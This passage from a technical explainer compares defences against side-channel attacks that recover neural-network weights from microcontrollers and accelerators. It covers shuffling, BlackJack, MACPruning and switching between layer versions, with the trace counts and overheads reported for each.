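If a chip processes a neuron's 64 weights in random order, it handles the target weight at any given moment in only one run out of 64, which divides the correct candidate's correlation by 64. The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so the attacker needs roughly 64² = 4,096 times as many as with a fixed order. Adding up the signal from all 64 moments works better, because the sum always includes the right one. It also includes the noise of the other 63, so the attacker still needs about 64 times as many traces as with a fixed order. In both cases the attacker has to target the individual product of the weight and its input, because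 the running sum contains an unknown selection of the other weights.

Ganesan and colleagues expect far more protection than this because they assume that the attacker needs a trace for every possible order. For 64 weights, that means about 10⁸⁹ traces, which would take 4 × 10⁷⁸ years to record at 1,000 traces per second. But a correlation attack does not need to see every order. By the rule of squares, an attack that needed 100 traces without shuffling would need about 410,000 with it, which would take seven minutes to record at the same speed. The real number is probably higher because wrong candidates also correlate with the signal.

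An earlier estimate also contradicts the idea that an attacker needs one trace for each possible order. *Make Shuffling Great Again* reports that Brosch and two co-authors expected about 47 million measurements to be enough for a shuffled network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons, far fewer than the roughly 1.3 trillion possible orders of fifteen multiplications alone.

Shuffling fails if the attacker can find out the order. Software usually generates the order with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which goes through a list and swaps each entry with a randomly chosen one. To choose the entry, the software divides a random number by the number of entries left and keeps the remainder. Ganesan and colleagues showed that on a Cortex-M0+, which has no hardware for division, the duration and power draw of the division depend on the numbers being divided. Their classifiers identified the random number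 correctly every time from a single trace. The attacker can then undo the shuffling in the trace and attack it like an unshuffled one.

An alternative, BlackJack, is a small circuit inside the processor that randomizes the order of the multiplications without using division. It splits the multiplications into groups, and at each step it picks a group at random and runs the next multiplication from it. With ten multiplications in two groups, this allows 252 orders, compared with 3.6 million for a full shuffle. The proposed version has 16 groups. Every run starts with the first multiplication of one of these groups, so a neuron's first weight comes first in one run out of 16, however many weights the neuron has. The number of traces needed grows with the square of that number, so recovering this weight would take about 256 times as many traces as without shuffling, compared with 4,096 times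 for a full shuffle of 64 weights.

In simulation, BlackJack added 0.56% to the running time on average, while ordinary software shuffling added between 40% and 271%. BlackJack's circuit would add 2.46% to the chip's area and 3.28% to its power consumption, including the random number generator.

But nobody has built the BlackJack chip. Ganesan and colleagues tested shuffling by loading precomputed random orders into an ordinary Cortex-M0+. Their attack then failed, and the copy it recovered of a digit-recognition network had an accuracy of 11.7% instead of 92.9%. They used 200 traces per network and report that using 1,000 made no difference. If shuffling multiplies the number of traces needed by hundreds or thousands, 1,000 is too few to show how many would defeat it. A software tool that checks circuit designs for leaks found none in BlackJack.

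*Make Shuffling Great Again* repairs the software version instead. Suppose the software must pick one of seven positions at random and draws the number 10, which stands for position 3 because dividing 10 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3. The repaired version first multiplies 10 by a secret number, say 3, and adds a random multiple of 7, say 28. It divides the result, 58, by 7, which leaves a remainder of 2. It then multiplies 2 by 5, a second secret number that reverses the multiplication by 3, using a method that needs no division. The result is 10, which again stands for position 3. An attacker who observes the division learns 58 and 2, but not the original 10 or the chosen position.

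On a Cortex-M4, the ordinary attack needed a few hundred traces against an unprotected network but failed with 50,000 against the repaired shuffling. The network was tiny, with seven inputs, and used 32-bit floating-point weights. For seven inputs, the rule of squares predicts that shuffling multiplies the number of traces needed by 49, so 50,000 should have been about enough. The failure suggests that the rule underestimates the protection from shuffling, at least against this attack. The researchers left attacks designed for shuffled traces to future work.

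The number of layers and neurons was still visible in the traces, and the attack still found the sign of the weight. The researchers suspect it found the sign only because most of the values in the computation were positive. Both weights they describe were also positive, so it is unclear whether the attack would identify a negative one.

The repaired shuffling slows the network down by 4% to 10% compared with no protection, and it needs two extra lists as long as the largest layer. Ganesan and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown of 40% to 271% for ordinary software shuffling, probably in part because they drew a new order for every neuron. *Make Shuffling Great Again* saves time by drawing one order per layer and using it for all the neurons, but an attacker who works out the order for one neuron then knows it for the whole layer.

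An attacker might get around the shuffling in both versions by varying only one input and targeting a neuron's finished sum instead of the product, because the sum does not depend on the order in which the products are added. As with the grouped weights on the Jetson boards, this would be easiest if the other inputs were zero, so an earlier shuffling design blocks such inputs. Neither study describes an attack on the finished sum.

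### Skipping multiplications at random

MACPruning, which Ding, Gongye and colleagues presented in 2025, randomly skips some of the multiplications in the first layer. The developer marks the pixels that matter most for accuracy. The device always processes those and skips each of the others with a set probability, such as one half. This shifts the later multiplications in time and hides which products the running sum contains. Each unimportant pixel before the targeted multiplication doubles the number of possible combinations, so its designers expected the number of traces an attacker needs to grow exponentially. The method loses some accuracy because the network processes an incomplete image.

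Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, got around this defence on a Cortex-M4. The original code was not public, so they wrote their own version from the published description and used it to protect an 8-bit network with five neurons in its first layer. They attacked seven weights of each neuron, 25 important and 10 unimportant ones in all, with up to 50,000 traces:

| Network | Important weights recovered | Unimportant weights recovered |
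|---|---|---|
| MACPruning on, ordinary attack | 3 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
| MACPruning on, with the bypass | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |

With no defence in place, the ordinary attack recovered 34 of the 35 weights. It missed the same important weight as the bypass did, so MACPruning gave no protection in this test.

The defence is flawed because processing an important pixel, processing an unimportant one and skipping one each leave a different pattern in the trace. The attacker can therefore tell which pixels the device skipped, correct the predictions and line up the remaining pieces of the trace. The attacker recovered the unimportant weights by luck, because on this chip a weight can leak during the next multiplication as well as its own.

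Casalino and colleagues argue that randomly skipping unimportant pixels would not protect the model even with better code. Even if important and unimportant pixels looked identical when processed, an attacker could still see which pixels the device skipped, and it never skips the important ones. If it skips each unimportant pixel half the time, the chance that it processes a particular one in all of 20 runs is about one in a million, so a few dozen traces would be enough to identify the important pixels. The researchers did not test this version on hardware.

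The 96% in the researchers' main result is 24 weights out of 25. For each weight, they assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier ones, and they left out the first weight of each neuron, which is hard to identify even without protection.

### Protecting accelerators already on the market

Most of these methods do not work on an accelerator such as Google's Edge TPU, because its owner cannot add circuits to it and its instructions do not allow a program to reorder or skip individual multiplications. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) instead train several versions of each layer, with different weights, so that any combination of versions gives a working network. The device uses a randomly chosen version of each layer in every run. With three versions of each of ten layers, there are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, possible networks.

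The Edge TPU cannot choose between versions with an if-statement. For convolutions, the program therefore computes all the versions in random order, multiplies the unwanted results by 0 and the chosen one by 1, and adds them up. This makes the protection slow:

| Network | Protected part | Accuracy | Inference time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition, 2 to 8 versions | Both layers | 96.6% → 95.3% to 97.2% | 3.4 to 5.6 times | 2.3 to 4.3 times |
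| CIFAR-10 classifier, 2 versions | All convolutional and fully connected layers | 72.4% → 71.9% | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| EfficientNet for the Edge TPU, 3 versions | First two layers | 87.4% → 87.1% | 3.2 times | 1.04 times |

Kurian and colleagues ran a standard leakage test, which compares traces recorded with one fixed input to traces recorded with random inputs, but did not try to recover any weights. A score above 4.5 counts as a detectable difference. In the digit network, two versions per layer lowered the second layer's peak score from 312 to 101. Because the score grows with the square root of the number of traces, reaching the same score now takes about ten times as many traces. The first layer's peak score fell only from 155 to 152.

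With eight versions trained to be as different as possible, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5, but the first layer's scores still peaked at 42. This test used 20,000 traces, while the earlier one used 100,000. With 100,000 traces, a score of 42 would be about 94, and a score of 4.5 would be about 10.

The paper attributes the first layer's high score to the inputs, which the method does not hide. That is plausible, because the test deliberately changes the inputs and would detect leakage from them even if the weights leaked nothing. The test therefore cannot show whether the weights are safe in the first layer, where attackers begin.

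The design also makes part of the attacker's work easier, because any combination of versions works and the attacker needs to recover only one version of each layer. If the device chooses each of eight versions equally often, the correlation for one version's weights falls to about an eighth, and the attacker needs roughly 64 times as many traces. This would considerably hinder an attack that already took millions of traces, but not one that took a few hundred.

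### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it makes harder | Cost | Needs new hardware? | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File encryption | Copying the stored model | Decryption at loading | No | Cold-boot attack read the decrypted weights |
| Enclave | Reading the model from memory | Not reported | A processor with enclave support | Attack recovered the first layer of one network |
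| Masking | Correlating the signal with any single value | 1.4 to 3.5 times the computing time, up to 5.9 times the area | Yes, for these accelerators | Heat-related leakage later broke a ModuloNET-type design |
| BlackJack | Finding the moment when a weight is in use | 0.56% more time, 2.46% more area, 3.28% more power | Yes | Attack failed with up to 1,000 traces, using preloaded orders |
| Repaired software shuffling | Finding the moment when a weight is in use | 4% to 10% more time | No | Attack failed with 50,000 traces on a tiny floating-point network |
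| MACPruning | Predicting the first layer's partial sums | Some accuracy | Not on a microcontroller | Bypass recovered 24 of 25 important weights |
| Switching layer versions | Collecting many traces of the same weights | 2.6 to 5.6 times the inference time | No | Leakage test only |

A manufacturer designing a new chip can choose BlackJack, which has a small overhead, or masking, which has a stronger theoretical basis. A product already on sale can use only the software methods. Of those that no published attack has broken, the repaired shuffling adds the least overhead on a microcontroller, though its only test used floating-point weights. INT8 weights should shuffle just as well, but an attacker may need fewer traces to recover them. On an Edge TPU, the only available method is switching versions, which makes the network run at less than half its normal speed.

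*Make Shuffling Great Again* suggests combining shuffling with masking, so that an attacker would have to find two moments in a shuffled trace instead of one. If each share had 64 possible positions and the two were shuffled independently, both would be at a given pair of moments in one run out of 4,096. The researchers have not yet tested this combination.
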